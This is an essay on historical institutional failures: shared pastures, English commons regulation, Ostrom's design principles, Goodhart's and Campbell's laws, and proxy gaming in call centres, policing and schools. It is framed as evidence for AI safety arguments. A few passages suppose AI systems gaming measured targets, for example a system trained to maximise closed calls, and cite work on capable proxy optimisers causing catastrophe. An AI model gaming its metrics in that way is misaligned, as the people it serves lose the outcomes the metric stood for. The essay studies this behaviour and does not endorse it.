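# Historical Institutional Failures as Evidence about Coordination and Misaligned Optimisation

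## What are historical failures supposed to prove?

Historical institutional failures are cases in which a community, company or government produced a result that almost nobody inside it wanted. For example, herders may graze a shared pasture bare, a fishing fleet may empty its own waters, or a school may raise its test scores while its pupils learn no more than before. Economists and political scientists have long collected such cases. AI safety researchers, who study how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, now cite them too. AI systems have little history of their own, so these researchers hope to learn something about them from human institutions.

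Historical failures are used to support two general claims. One is that people who each act reasonably can together produce an outcome that none of them wants. The other is that strong pressure to meet a measured target can make it diverge from the goal it stood for. These claims are interesting mainly because neither requires anyone to be malicious or foolish. If they are true, they apply even to well-run organisations full of decent people.

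### Ten herders and a pasture

Ten herders share a pasture, and each can add one cow. An extra cow earns its owner 10, but it also eats grass that the other animals would have eaten, which costs every herder 1.5, including the owner. The owner therefore gains 8.5, while the group gains 10 and loses 15, a net loss of 5. If all ten add a cow, each earns 10, loses 1.5 for each of the ten cows, and ends up 5 worse off than at the start.

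Adding a cow always leaves a herder 8.5 better off than holding back, and that is why the herders are trapped. If *m* of the other nine have already added a cow, a herder who holds back ends at −1.5*m*, while one who adds a cow ends at 8.5 − 1.5*m*. When six herders have added cows, each of the six is still 1 ahead of where they began. A seventh cow leaves all seven owners 0.5 below where they began, but any owner who then gave up the extra cow would lose another 8.5.

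The trap arises only when the owner's gain from adding a cow exceeds the owner's share of the harm (10 against 1.5) but is less than the total harm (10 against 15). If each cow did only 0.5 of harm to each herder, the total would be 5, and the village would benefit from adding all ten. A single person who owned the whole pasture would bear the full 15 and so would not buy the cow.

This situation is a *social dilemma*. In *Social Dilemmas*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1980) defined it as a situation in which each person gets a higher payoff for defecting, no matter what the others do, but everyone gets a lower payoff if all defect than if all cooperate. With two people it is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each suspect does better by confessing, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Dawes also pointed out an error in the version told by Garrett Hardin, the ecologist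 whose 1968 essay made the pasture example famous. Hardin set the harm from an extra animal roughly equal to the owner's gain, but in a social dilemma the harm must be greater than the gain.

*The Commons Dilemma Game* (Dawes, 1973) restates the pasture problem as a game with cash payoffs. Each of ten players receives $20 for cooperating. A player who defects receives another $100, but each defection costs the group $120, split equally among all ten. Defecting leaves a player $88 better off whatever the others do, but if everyone defects, everyone gets nothing.

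Real players often do not defect. Dawes explained that the payoffs define the dilemma, but people act on everything they care about, including conscience, social norms and the welfare of others. From the experiments he reviewed, he hypothesised that cooperation depends on people understanding the dilemma they are in and having some reason to expect that others will not defect. A dilemma on paper therefore does not guarantee that herders will ruin their pasture, and neither does self-interest. Dawes pointed out that Adam Smith's baker, who feeds the town while pursuing his own profit, is in a different situation from the herders because his side effects on other people are good.

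Some groups also get stuck because their members are not sure enough that others will cooperate. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, analysed two hunters who can each chase a hare, worth 3 whatever the other does, or hunt a stag together, worth 4 each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0, so the stag is worth pursuing only for a hunter who is more than 75 per cent sure that the other will join. This is a pure coordination problem. Each hunter would switch to the stag if sure that the other would, so a credible promise solves it. The same promise would not help the herders, since each would gain by breaking it.

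In practice, a prisoner's dilemma can be hard to tell from a stag hunt. Skyrms took a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. He then let the game repeat, with a 60 per cent chance of another round each time. Two players who cooperate until betrayed can now expect 7.5 each, while someone who always defects against such a player can expect 7. Cooperation is now the best reply to cooperation, while defection is still the best reply to defection (5 against 4), so the game has become a stag hunt. To work out which game a village was playing, a historian therefore has to know how long the villagers expected to keep dealing with one another.

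*Coordination failure* is the broad term for both. It means an outcome that all the parties would exchange for another available one, but that none can escape by acting alone. Many disasters don't fit this definition. If the herders misjudged how much grass the pasture grew, they needed better information. If an official sold grazing rights that belonged to the village and kept the money, the official would not want to exchange the outcome. The ruined grass looks the same in all these cases, which is a good reason to distrust any argument that infers the cause from the ruin alone.

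### Calls closed and problems solved

An invented call centre illustrates the claim about measured targets. Its owner wants customers' problems solved, but counts closed calls because they are easier to count. The number of closed calls is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for a harder-to-measure goal. Some gap between a proxy and its goal is almost unavoidable. As *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* explains, people build proxies with limited time and money, and information about long-run outcomes arrives too late to include. In the call centre, a call is counted as closed before the owner can know whether the customer's problem will return the following week.

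At first the owner only watches the number of closed calls, and a typical agent closes 40 calls a day and solves 36 problems. The owner then adds a small bonus per call. Agents cut the small talk, close 50 calls and solve 42 problems. Pleased with this, the owner ties all pay to the count and dismisses the slowest agents every month. Agents now close 90 calls but solve 30 problems, because they rush customers, pass them on or hang up. Both changes increase *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly rewards, selection or search push a system towards higher values of a proxy.

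The gap between calls closed and problems solved grew from 4 to 8 after the first change, which left customers better served, and to 60 after the second, which left them worse served. Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish a widening gap from a worse outcome. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises the AI literature as finding that the gap widens with pressure and comes from the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends. Pressure could still improve outcomes for quite a while if that is true, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against assuming that every proxy turns harmful or that stronger optimisation always hurts the goal.

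Theorists have begun to work out when optimising a proxy turns from helpful to harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats optimisation pressure as adjustable and proves what it calls Goldilocks' Law: even when designers can convey only a little about what they want, there is some proxy that improves on the status quo if the agent pursuing it is sufficiently constrained. In the same model, an agent capable enough to push that kind of proxy to its limit causes catastrophe. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports results in which selecting hard on a proxy goes from useful to useless to harmful as very large errors in the proxy become more common relative to very large values of the goal. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Campbell's law is a closely related maxim in social policy.

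The last stage of the invented call centre is a *proxy failure*, which means that rewarding a proxy, or selecting for it, weakens its link to the goal. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to brains and animal evolution as well as to offices. Hanging up on customers is *gaming*, which means raising a measured score by means that do not serve the goal. Outright falsification is the extreme case. The wider category is *misaligned optimisation*, the effective pursuit of an objective that differs from what the designers or the affected people want. The pursuit is effective in the call centre because agents who close 90 calls a day are very good at the job the owner pays them for.

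### Why look to history at all

Both claims can be worked out in theory, as the examples of the herders and the call centre show. But theory alone can't establish that any real pasture ever had those payoffs, or that the herders failed to meet and agree a limit. Experiments help up to a point. Ten students can play Dawes's game in an afternoon, but nobody can assign whole societies to different systems of land tenure and wait a century. The historical record covers generations of people whose livelihoods were at stake.

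Advanced AI supplied a further reason to study past cases, because for a long time there was no direct record of advanced AI to consult. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, addresses what an earlier international report called the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on thin evidence may adopt useless rules, and those that wait may act too late. The California report therefore recommends comparison with past cases, alongside modelling and simulation, and draws lessons from tobacco, energy and the early internet. It also says that no two situations of technological change are entirely parallel, and it declines to attribute the motives of tobacco and oil companies to AI companies.

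But they also observe that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do great harm. Precedent adds little when theory is as good as physics, but theories of how institutions behave are nowhere near that good, so historical cases have to provide more of the evidence.

### Four things a case can support

How strongly a case supports a claim depends on what the claim is. A call centre run by an Israeli bank is a good test case. *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown, Gans and colleagues, 2005) covers a full year of calls to this small centre in 1999, about 450,000 of them from customers who asked for a human agent. From January to October, 7 per cent of the served calls lasted under ten seconds. The centre's manager discovered that most of these very short calls came from agents who hung up on customers to get extra rest, and in October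 the centre took steps to stop it. In November and December the figure was 2 per cent.

An *existence claim* says that something can happen, and one well-documented case is enough to establish it. This case shows that a call centre's records can list many calls as "service" even though the agent served nobody. It therefore refutes the claim that such a thing could never happen.

The claim that the agents hung up because the bank paid them by the call is a *mechanism claim*, a claim about which process produced the outcome, and it needs evidence that distinguishes it from rival explanations. Brown and colleagues remark that, in call centres generally, agents who hang up on customers are often responding to incentive schemes that overvalue short calls or high call counts, but they do not report that this bank had such a scheme. Tired agents might hang up under any pay rule. The bank's pay records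 would help to distinguish these explanations. So would records of what agents did just after each suspicious call, since an agent trying to raise a call count should take the next customer at once, while one who wants a rest should not. The fall from 7 to 2 per cent suggests that management could influence the behaviour, but it is consistent with both explanations.

Brown and colleagues say it is "not uncommon" for agents to do this, but that is an informed impression without a count behind it. A *frequency claim* needs a known population of cases that includes the successes. Here, that would be a list of call centres that pay by the call, including those where the scheme worked well. The Israeli centre is only one case, but it has an advantage over famous disasters because the researchers chose it for its unusually complete data on queues and came across the hang-ups along the way.

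Finally, someone might cite the bank as a warning about AI systems that answer customers' calls. This is a *transfer claim*, a claim that what held in the historical cases will hold in a different kind of system. It requires a known mechanism and some reason to think that the new system shares the parts the mechanism depends on, so it is open to doubt on both points. If the bank's agents wanted rest, the lesson doesn't apply, because software does not get tired. But it may well apply to a system trained to close as many calls as possible if the agents were trying to raise a count.

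### Illustration and test

Adding historical cases does not necessarily strengthen the evidence for a theory. In *The Uses of Comparative History in Macrosocial Inquiry*, a survey of how scholars use historical comparison, Skocpol and Somers (1980) describe books that set out a theory and then show it at work in one country after another. Such cases can clarify a theory and help its author refine it, but no number of them can validate it, because the author chose them with the theory already in mind. Skocpol and Somers say that the general theory in a well-known study of collective violence in France, Germany and Italy would have lost nothing had the book covered one country instead of three. Catalogues that pair each feared AI disaster with historical precedents are illustrations of this kind. They can make a danger vivid and show that something like it has happened before, but adding more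 entries does not test the theory.

A test uses evidence that could have come out against the theory. Skocpol and Somers give the example of Gary Hamilton, a sociologist who asked why Chinese buyers in the nineteenth century took so few Western textiles. Poor marketing could not explain why China differed from other non-Western countries, and Confucian culture could not explain why the Chinese had willingly bought foreign goods in earlier periods. Hamilton's own explanation, competition for social status, fitted both comparisons. Each comparison could have supported the rival explanation it ruled out. This still falls well short of an experiment because, as Skocpol and Somers concede, history rarely if ever supplies exactly the cases that a controlled comparison needs.

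If an author describes cases in enough detail, readers can sometimes test explanations the author didn't. Skocpol and Somers noted that Jeffery Paige's book on peasant revolts described Peru, Angola and Vietnam at such length that sceptics could search the accounts for other explanations. Somers had co-written a critique that did so. S. N. Eisenstadt, writing on empires, split his cases into fragments and placed each where it suited his argument, which left sceptics much less evidence to examine. Most of the failures that circulate as warnings about AI are described in even smaller fragments, often a sentence or two long.

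## Does the history of shared resources support the tragedy of the commons?

The best-known example, the overgrazed English common, comes from "The Tragedy of the Commons", a six-page essay on population growth that Garrett Hardin published in *Science* in December 1968. Hardin wanted societies to limit how many children people could have, and he used a shared pasture to explain why he did not expect voluntary restraint to work. Many later readers thought the pasture was a real case from English history.

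### Hardin's pasture

Hardin's argument starts from a pasture that anyone may use and that can feed only so many animals. He allowed that war, poaching and disease may keep people and herds below this limit for centuries. Once life becomes secure, herds can grow to the limit. Each herder then has the same reason to add an animal as the ten herders with their extra cows, but Hardin's herders keep adding animals beyond the first until the pasture fails.

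Hardin's argument also depends on two unstated premises: the herders never agree on a limit, and nobody imposes one on them. Hardin thought limits were possible. His remedies were private property and what he called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning rules such as taxes that people accept because they bind everyone else too. A village that fined its own members for overstocking would be using the second remedy.

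Hardin's premises lead to overuse, but not necessarily to ruin. Fairlie, in *A Short History of Enclosure in Britain*, an essay hostile to the privatisation of common land, objects that a herder who keeps adding animals to worn-out grass earns less and less on the money invested in them, and at some point would do better to invest elsewhere. That is right, but if herders stop only when another animal would no longer be profitable for its owner, they will already have more animals than is best for the group. Whether overuse becomes ruin depends on the land, since grass may recover in a few seasons while soil washed off a hillside may not return in a lifetime.

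Hardin took his pasture example from William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford economist who published two lectures on population in 1833. In a passage that Fairlie reprints, Lloyd asks why the cattle on a common are so stunted and why the ground is so much barer than in the enclosed fields next to it. He answers that when a man puts too many cattle on his own field, the extra grass they eat comes from his own animals' share, but on a common most of it comes from other people's. Lloyd does not identify a particular common or give any livestock numbers in the passage.

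Even if the cattle were as thin as Lloyd said, the comparison is weak. *Who had access to common land?* (Shaw-Taylor, 2025) reports that the permanent commons were often heath, fen or moorland. Their grass may therefore have been poorer to begin with. People who could see the fields also disagreed about them. A 1767 pamphlet, *An Enquiry into the Reasons for and against Inclosing the Open Fields*, claims that some newly enclosed land could not keep as many animals as before, largely because it lacked the corn and straw that the open fields had supplied. The pamphlet is also partisan, and it concedes that many of the enclosed animals would probably be worth more.

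Neither Lloyd nor Hardin carried out a historical study. The *Editor's Introduction* (2016) to a journal issue on the commons says that Hardin was mainly concerned with population and used the English common only as a metaphor. It also says that his major mistake was to treat English commons as unmanaged.

### Who could graze an English common

An English common was land where several people had the right to graze animals, and sometimes to gather fuel, without owning or renting it. Shaw-Taylor estimates that perhaps half of England and Wales was common land in 1500. Grazing rights came either with land in the village's open fields, where families farmed scattered strips, or with particular cottages. People who had neither could not lawfully graze animals on the common.

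In 1798 the Buckinghamshire village of Weston Turville had 53 dwellings that each came with the right to graze two cows, a bullock and six sheep on the common. Labourers made up 64 per cent of the adult men but only 13 to 18 per cent of the tenants of these dwellings. Farmers held 69 per cent of the tenancies, and some held as many as five. Shaw-Taylor found similar results elsewhere and concluded that 85 per cent of agricultural labourers had no access to common land at the end of the eighteenth century.

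In *Co-operation and conflict*, a study of English commons from 1500 to 1700, Healey describes wider access. He thinks most people in areas with commons had some form of access, though perhaps not to the most lucrative grazing. The two historians may both be right, since they write about different periods and Healey counts rights such as gathering peat as well as grazing, but neither describes a pasture open to all.

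Restricting the rights also limited the size of the herd. If all 53 households at Weston Turville had used their cottage rights in full, they would have put out 106 cows, 53 bullocks and 318 sheep. Holders of field land could lawfully add more animals, but only in proportion to their acres.

### How villages limited the animals

Many medieval manors, or lords' estates, limited grazing by a rule called levancy and couchancy, which allowed commoners to graze only as many animals as their holding could feed through the winter. Commoners could not easily raise this limit unless they bought hay. Healey notes that the rule was especially effective against large-scale graziers when villages also banned hay imports. However, it did not guarantee a sensible total, because the number of animals a village could feed in winter might differ from the number its summer grass could support.

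Over time many villages adopted *stints*, which limited the number of animals allowed for each cottage or for a given area of land. In 1591 a survey of the Duchy of Lancaster's southern estates recorded the grazing customs of 29 manors. Twenty-one relied on stints alone, and another three stinted sheep but not cattle. The other five, all in forest country, had no numerical limit. Healey explains that commons there tended to be larger and villagers had less reason to count animals. The survey is unusually good evidence because nobody picked these manors for having managed their commons well or badly. But it covers only their rules, which may not reflect the condition of the pasture.

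Not all stints were conservation measures. In *Stints and sustainability*, Winchester and Straughton (2010) argue that pressure on grazing was only one reason for introducing them. Some stints in the northern uplands grew out of an older practice of grazing animals on private forest pastures. Stinting also turned a right that belonged to a particular farm into a right to graze a certain number of animals, which its holder could transfer separately from the farm, sometimes at a profit.

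### Counting other people's sheep

A grazing limit works only if somebody counts the animals. On the hypothetical pasture where an extra cow gained its owner 8.5, a village that caught half of all offenders would need a fine of more than 17 to deter them. Catching offenders is also unpleasant work that mostly benefits other people.

In English villages, the manor court usually did this work, meeting under the lord's authority. *Governing England through the Manor Courts, 1550–1850* (Waddell, 2012) shows that householders in many communities met regularly as jurors, set local rules and checked that their neighbours obeyed them. The most active courts seem to have been in the Midlands and the north. The court of Castlerigg and Derwentwater in Cumberland had about 22 officers a year in the later sixteenth century, including inspectors of pigs and fences.

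Overseeing common fields could be dangerous. In 1621 the overseers at Broughton Gifford in Wiltshire reported that William Harding had refused to account for his sheep and had violently resisted them, so they had to drive the flock to the pound by force. At Laxton in Nottinghamshire, where stinting was in use by 1635, a man was brought before the court in 1667 for overstocking the commons with sheep, according to a record held by the University of Nottingham. Such cases are hard to interpret because they show both that officers enforced the rules and that people broke them, and because the court rolls leave out offenders whom nobody reported.

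It is also unclear how far the villagers governed themselves. *Managing Communal Resources* (2022) finds comparable sets of byelaws even on commons outside any manor's control, so graziers apparently did not need a lord to organise them. But Winchester's *Statute and Local Custom* (2008) questions the usual view that each village's byelaws grew out of local conditions, because the byelaws of different places were so alike. Villagers may have been applying customs and statutes shared across much of the country.

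### What ended the commons

The best-known reply to Hardin from English history is *No Tragedy on the Commons* (1985), by the political scientist Susan Buck, who published it as Susan Jane Buck Cox. She argued that the traditional system "succeeded in its time" and had no inherent flaw, and she called its record a triumph. Yet she attributed the decline of the commons partly to widespread abuse of the rules, along with land reforms and the industrial revolution. "Triumph" is too strong if abuse was common enough to help bring the system down.

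Later historians are more cautious. Healey says that nobody can be certain how well the regulation worked. He takes the long life of many commons as a sign that it could succeed, but thinks some villages may have failed to cope with growing populations and commercial farming. This may have created the conditions for enclosure, which abolished common rights and reallocated the land as private plots. Even Fairlie grants that people sometimes over-exploited poorly regulated commons.

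Some of the overstocking may have been strategic. Healey mentions wealthy farmers who bought cottages or common rights hoping to exploit a village's pasture. Fairlie adds that anyone who expected to gain from enclosure had a reason to overstock the common, since worn-out pasture made the whole system look inefficient. Ruining pasture for that purpose would not be a coordination failure, because the person overstocking it wanted the result.

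In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries most enclosure took place under Acts of Parliament, which compensated the owners of common rights with land of their own. Parliament could abolish a healthy common as easily as a ruined one, so the disappearance of commons is poor evidence that villagers had overgrazed them. To show that overgrazing led to enclosure, a historian would need evidence that villages with more overgrazing enclosed sooner than similar villages with less.

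History & Policy (2011) reports that farmers have cut sheep numbers, sometimes massively, on the 554,000 hectares of common land left in England and Wales. They have done so since the 1990s under agreements with government agencies, mainly to protect wildlife and fragile landscapes. The earlier flocks were evidently too large for that purpose, but they may not have been too large for the land to keep feeding them.

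### Open access and common property

Hardin's pasture and the English commons are both *common-pool resources*, meaning they are hard to fence off and whatever one user takes is lost to the others. Hardin described *open access*, in which nobody may be excluded and no rule limits use. Weston Turville instead had something closer to *common property*, in which a defined group sets rules of use and can keep outsiders off, although the lord legally owned the soil.

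Economists who study property rights emphasize this difference. *The Tragedy of "The Tragedy of the Commons"* argues that Hardin was wrong to blame free choice in a world of limited resources, and that earlier work on property rights had already traced the problem to non-exclusive rights of use.

The same confusion affects an example that Hardin gave later. His encyclopedia article *Tragedy of the Commons* describes satellite photographs from 1974 that showed a dark patch of 390 square miles in northern Africa. The patch was a fenced ranch with plenty of grass, surrounded by devastated, unowned land where nomads grazed their herds. The ranch's owners had divided it into five parts and grazed one part each year, leaving the others to recover. Hardin credited private property. But herders who fenced a shared pasture and rested four-fifths of it every year should have produced much the same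 dark patch. The photographs are evidence about open access, but not about how common property would have done.

In the early 1990s Hardin conceded that his title should have referred to the "unmanaged" commons. He was giving up the claim that sharing a resource is enough to destroy it, but his reasoning about incentives still holds wherever nothing limits use. Fairlie, who quotes the concession, calls it a retraction, but it is better understood as narrowing the argument.

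The restricted claim is true by definition if a "managed" commons means one that nobody has overgrazed, because no case could then count against it. A test of the claim has to identify management by features that are visible before the outcome is known, such as a list of entitled users or an officer who counts the sheep.

### Ostrom's cases

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University, looked for such features in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Anthropologists, historians and engineers had already written hundreds of studies of particular fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, often without knowing of one another's work. Ostrom and her colleagues searched for studies that described the resource, its users, their rules and the results in enough detail to compare, and coded them on standard forms. She hoped to find specific rules that successful groups shared, but the rules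 varied too much from place to place, so she looked for more general features that they had in common.

One of her successful cases was Törbel, a Swiss mountain village that the anthropologist Robert Netting had studied. Its residents formed an association in 1483 to regulate their high summer pasture, forests and waste land, and denied rights in the common to outsiders who bought land in the village. A rule of 1517 allowed each citizen to send up only as many cows as he could feed over the winter, which is the same as the English rule of levancy and couchancy. A local official fined anyone who sent too many and kept half of each fine, which gave him a personal reason to enforce a rule that otherwise mostly benefited his neighbours.

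Around Valencia in Spain, farmers have shared the water of the River Turia for centuries. Eighty-four irrigators on two of the canals met in a monastery in 1435 to approve written regulations. The farmers along a canal take water in turn, and each may take what the crops need as long as none is wasted. A farmer who is not ready when the water arrives has to wait for the next round. Ostrom noticed that taking turns makes monitoring easy, because when one farmer's turn is ending and he would like a little longer, the next farmer is there waiting for the water. Disputes go before a water court that meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral, where elected representatives of the canals hear both sides in public.

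Mawelle, a fishing village in southern Sri Lanka, was one of the failures Elinor Ostrom described. Its villagers fished from the beach with enormous nets that each took a whole crew to haul. Only a few nets could work at once, so the villagers rotated them to give each a fair share of the good places and good days. But they had no effective limit on the number of nets, and when better transport and rising prices made fish more valuable, people bought more nets to get more turns. National regulations provided for a limit, but political influence kept officials from enforcing it.

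An invented example shows why a fair rotation made this worse. Suppose that a season's catch is worth 100, that a net costs 2 a season to run, and that extra nets do not increase the catch. With 20 nets, each earns 5 and makes a profit of 3, so the village's surplus is 60. A newcomer's twenty-first net would earn nearly 4.8 and make a profit of almost 2.8, so it is worth buying, even though all of its income comes from turns that others would have had. Adding nets remains profitable until there are 50, when each earns only the 2 it costs. The village then catches as many fish as before but has no surplus, so the incentives Hardin described can make everyone poorer without depleting the fish.

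### Eight principles and an English check

Ostrom derived eight *design principles* from her cases. She called them speculative and did not claim that a commons needs all of them to survive. The table lists each one with evidence from England, mostly from Healey's account.

| Principle | What it requires | Evidence from England |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Users know who has rights and where the resource ends | In 1670 Bausley, on the Welsh border, barred residents without common rights |
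| Rules that fit | Limits suit local conditions, and benefits match contributions | Winter-feed rules and stints in proportion to land |
| Collective choice | Most people bound by the rules can help change them | Jurors set byelaws, but usually came from the established tenants |
| Monitoring | Those who check on use are users or answer to them | Villages appointed field officers, usually every year |
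| Graduated sanctions | Penalties rise with the seriousness and repetition of an offence | Fines ranged from token sums to heavy ones |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Manor courts met locally, some as often as every three weeks |
| Recognition | Governments let users make their own rules | Royal courts heard disputes over custom, but Parliament later abolished many rights |
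| Nested layers | Large systems are built up from smaller ones | Weak: quarrels between villages went to higher courts |

English villages therefore had most of what Ostrom recommended, and most of their commons disappeared anyway. A defender of the principles can reply that the seventh failed when Parliament withdrew its recognition. That may well be true, but the reply also shows how easily eight general conditions can explain any outcome after the event. A fair test has to score each case against the principles without knowing how the case turned out.

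### Testing the principles

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás (2010) examined 91 studies for evidence for or against each principle and concluded that the principles were well supported on the whole. They also split three of the principles in two, making eleven in all. They separated boundaries around the users from boundaries around the resource, rules that fit local conditions from rules that match benefits to contributions, and monitoring the users from monitoring the resource. Critics had objected particularly to the boundary principle because some users, such as herders who follow the rain, need flexible boundaries.

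Ninety-one studies are much better evidence than a handful, but they are not a random sample of the world's commons. Researchers chose the places for their own reasons and judged success by their own standards. Those who wrote after 1990 could also have read Ostrom, and researchers who expect to find graduated sanctions in a thriving village are likely to notice them.

Jacopo Baggio and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, examined which combinations of principles were associated with success in 69 cases of fishing, forestry and irrigation. Clear limits on who could use the resource mattered more when it was mobile, like fish, and monitoring mattered more when it was stationary. Rules that fitted local conditions and a fair balance between what people contributed and what they received mattered in all three settings. Someone designing a new commons would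 therefore do better to choose principles that suit the resource than to work through a standard checklist.

Randomised trials provide stronger evidence about cause and effect. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (2021), by Tara Slough and colleagues, reports coordinated trials in six countries. The trials introduced community monitoring to 400 randomly chosen communities and compared them with 347 others. Most of the 400 took it up, and on average monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource and increased users' satisfaction. Because the communities were chosen at random, their existing habits of cooperation cannot easily explain the difference. But the trials lasted only about a year and tested only one of the eight principles.

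### Small, local and old

Ostrom chose her successful institutions because they had lasted, so they were bound to look durable. The youngest was already more than a century old. A village that adopted all her principles in 1500 and had ruined its pasture by 1520 would probably have left too little evidence to study. The failed institutions she studied help to correct for this, but those cases come from the twentieth century, while many of the successes began long before it. Roads, rising prices and ambitious national governments could therefore explain some of the difference she attributed to her principles.

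The groups were also small. Ostrom limited her study to resources within a single country, on which between 50 and 15,000 people depended heavily. Families in Törbel could also expect a long future together, much more than strangers who share an ocean can, and that expectation favoured cooperation in Skyrms's repeated game.

Whether a commons succeeded also depends on whose interests one counts. Common property protects pasture partly by excluding people. Törbel kept newcomers off its pasture, and at Weston Turville most labourers had no rights to lose when enclosure came. A commons can therefore serve its members very well without benefiting neighbours who have no rights to it.

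### What is left of Hardin's claim

Törbel alone is enough to refute Hardin's claim that everyone who shares a commons rushes towards ruin, if the claim is taken as universal. Still, people following their own interests can waste a shared resource, as the net owners of Mawelle did when they spent their village's surplus on nets. The famous English commons have rarely provided clear examples of this. Better-documented examples come from the sea, including the collapse of the Newfoundland cod.

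None of this evidence can show how often shared resources are ruined. Ostrom chose her cases for what they could teach, the review used cases that other people had chosen, and the trials measured the effect of a programme. The 1591 survey comes closest to a suitable starting point because it covers 29 manors regardless of their success. Researchers would still have to find out what happened to the grass on each manor, including the five forest manors where nobody had set a limit on the number of animals.

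## What happened when institutions rewarded a measured target?

The British economist Charles Goodhart coined the law named after him at a conference in Sydney in 1975. He was then an adviser at the Bank of England, and his subject was money. He said that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. The better-known version, about measures that become targets, comes from a 1997 restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Goodhart's own claim was narrower and concerned patterns that officials find in past data and then rely on to steer an economy.

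### A remark about the money supply

In the early 1970s central banks hoped to control inflation by controlling the quantity of money. Economists can count money narrowly, as cash and current accounts (M1), or broadly, with interest-bearing deposits included (M3). They fitted equations that predicted people's holdings of each from incomes, prices and interest rates. With a reliable equation, a central bank could work out how fast the quantity of money could grow while inflation stayed low.

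In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 Bank of England research paper, Hacche fitted such equations to data from late 1963 to autumn 1971 and tested them by forecasting the next ten quarters. The M3 equation forecast too little money in nine of the ten, and in eight of those the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, a measure of its usual inaccuracy. The M1 equation missed by that much in only two quarters.

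Hacche blamed a change in banking. In September 1971 the Bank of England removed its ceilings on lending, and the big banks gave up their agreement on interest rates and began bidding for large deposits. This gave companies a new reason to hold interest-bearing money. According to Needham's (2014) history of British monetary policy, broad money had grown by 72 per cent by the time the authorities in effect abandoned the new policy in December 1973. Hacche's equation for M3 worked better once he included the interest rate on certificates of deposit, which banks had started to issue in their own names.

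None of this involved anyone gaming a target. *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2010) points out that Britain did not publish a monetary target until July 1976. The British evidence loosely fits Goodhart's original wording, because the equation failed after officials changed how they controlled credit, but it fits the popular version badly.

Goodhart had other countries in mind too. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the phrase reposted on a central-banking blog, explains that each country tended to target whichever kind of money had shown the most stable relationship with incomes, and that the relationship then broke down most badly for the kind chosen. Chance explains part of that, because anyone who picks the best-looking of several equations is partly picking the luckiest, and should expect it to do worse afterwards even if nobody reacts to the choice.

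Britain may not have chosen its target that way. Hotson, who worked at the Bank as a junior economist for most of the period, says it was clear from the start that no usable statistical model of M3 existed. He thinks the target was a device for restraining government spending. Ministers could also ignore the target, as in July 1980, when the Thatcher government cut interest rates although money was still growing faster than the target allowed. The government had accepted that its policy was tight enough.

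The same account calls Goodhart's remark a humorous line based on "limited empirical observation". Radix UK's *Big data* quotes an interview in which he said he was better known for this "throwaway line" than for hundreds of more serious articles.

### Campbell's anecdotes

In a 1979 essay on evaluating social programmes, reprinted as Campbell (2011), the American psychologist Donald Campbell made the broader claim that the more officials use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. He took his evidence seriously but admitted that it was "predominantly anecdotal".

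Campbell's best evidence was a comparison between votes and census figures in Chicago. Voting had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right to, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. Elections and censuses differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

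Several of his other examples involve no lying. When an employment office judged its staff by how many cases they handled, they held quick, useless interviews. When it judged them by how many people they placed in jobs, they concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

The police examples are worse. Some departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. They could do this by recording complaints only after solving them, or by persuading a burglar caught in the act to confess to other burglaries in return for a lighter sentence. Jerome Skolnick, the sociologist whose research Campbell used, believed that many of these burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed. When that happens, the statistic is wrong, the sentence is too light, and the police no longer have a reason to look for the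 real culprit.

Campbell did not think corruption was inevitable. He noted that the American cost-of-living index seemed relatively immune, although officials used it to make decisions, and he wanted researchers to find out why. He also noted that an outside evaluator had exposed the cheating in Texarkana, where private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains had taught the answers to questions on the final test.

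### Paying for arithmetic and losing writing

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) built a mathematical model of problems like the employment office's. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. A bonus for one task makes the worker try harder at it but can also draw effort away from the rest.

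Suppose a teacher on a flat salary spends 20 hours a week on arithmetic and 20 on writing. The school can test arithmetic cheaply, so it offers a bonus for arithmetic scores. The teacher then spends 28 hours on arithmetic and 16 on writing. She works four hours more and the scores rise, but whether her pupils are better off depends on how much an hour of writing is worth compared with an hour of arithmetic. If they are worth the same, the total value rises from 40 to 44. If writing is worth twice as much, the total stays at 60. If it is worth three times as much, the total falls from 80 to 76.

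These numbers come from two equations. The teacher chooses her arithmetic hours *a* and writing hours *w* so that *a* + *w*/2 = 30 + *b* and *w* + *a*/2 = 30, where *b* is the strength of the bonus (first 0, then 6). The terms *w*/2 and *a*/2 are included because time spent on one subject makes the other more tiring. Without them, the bonus would add six hours of arithmetic and not change the hours of writing. Some tasks make each other easier, and then a bonus for one can increase the time spent on both.

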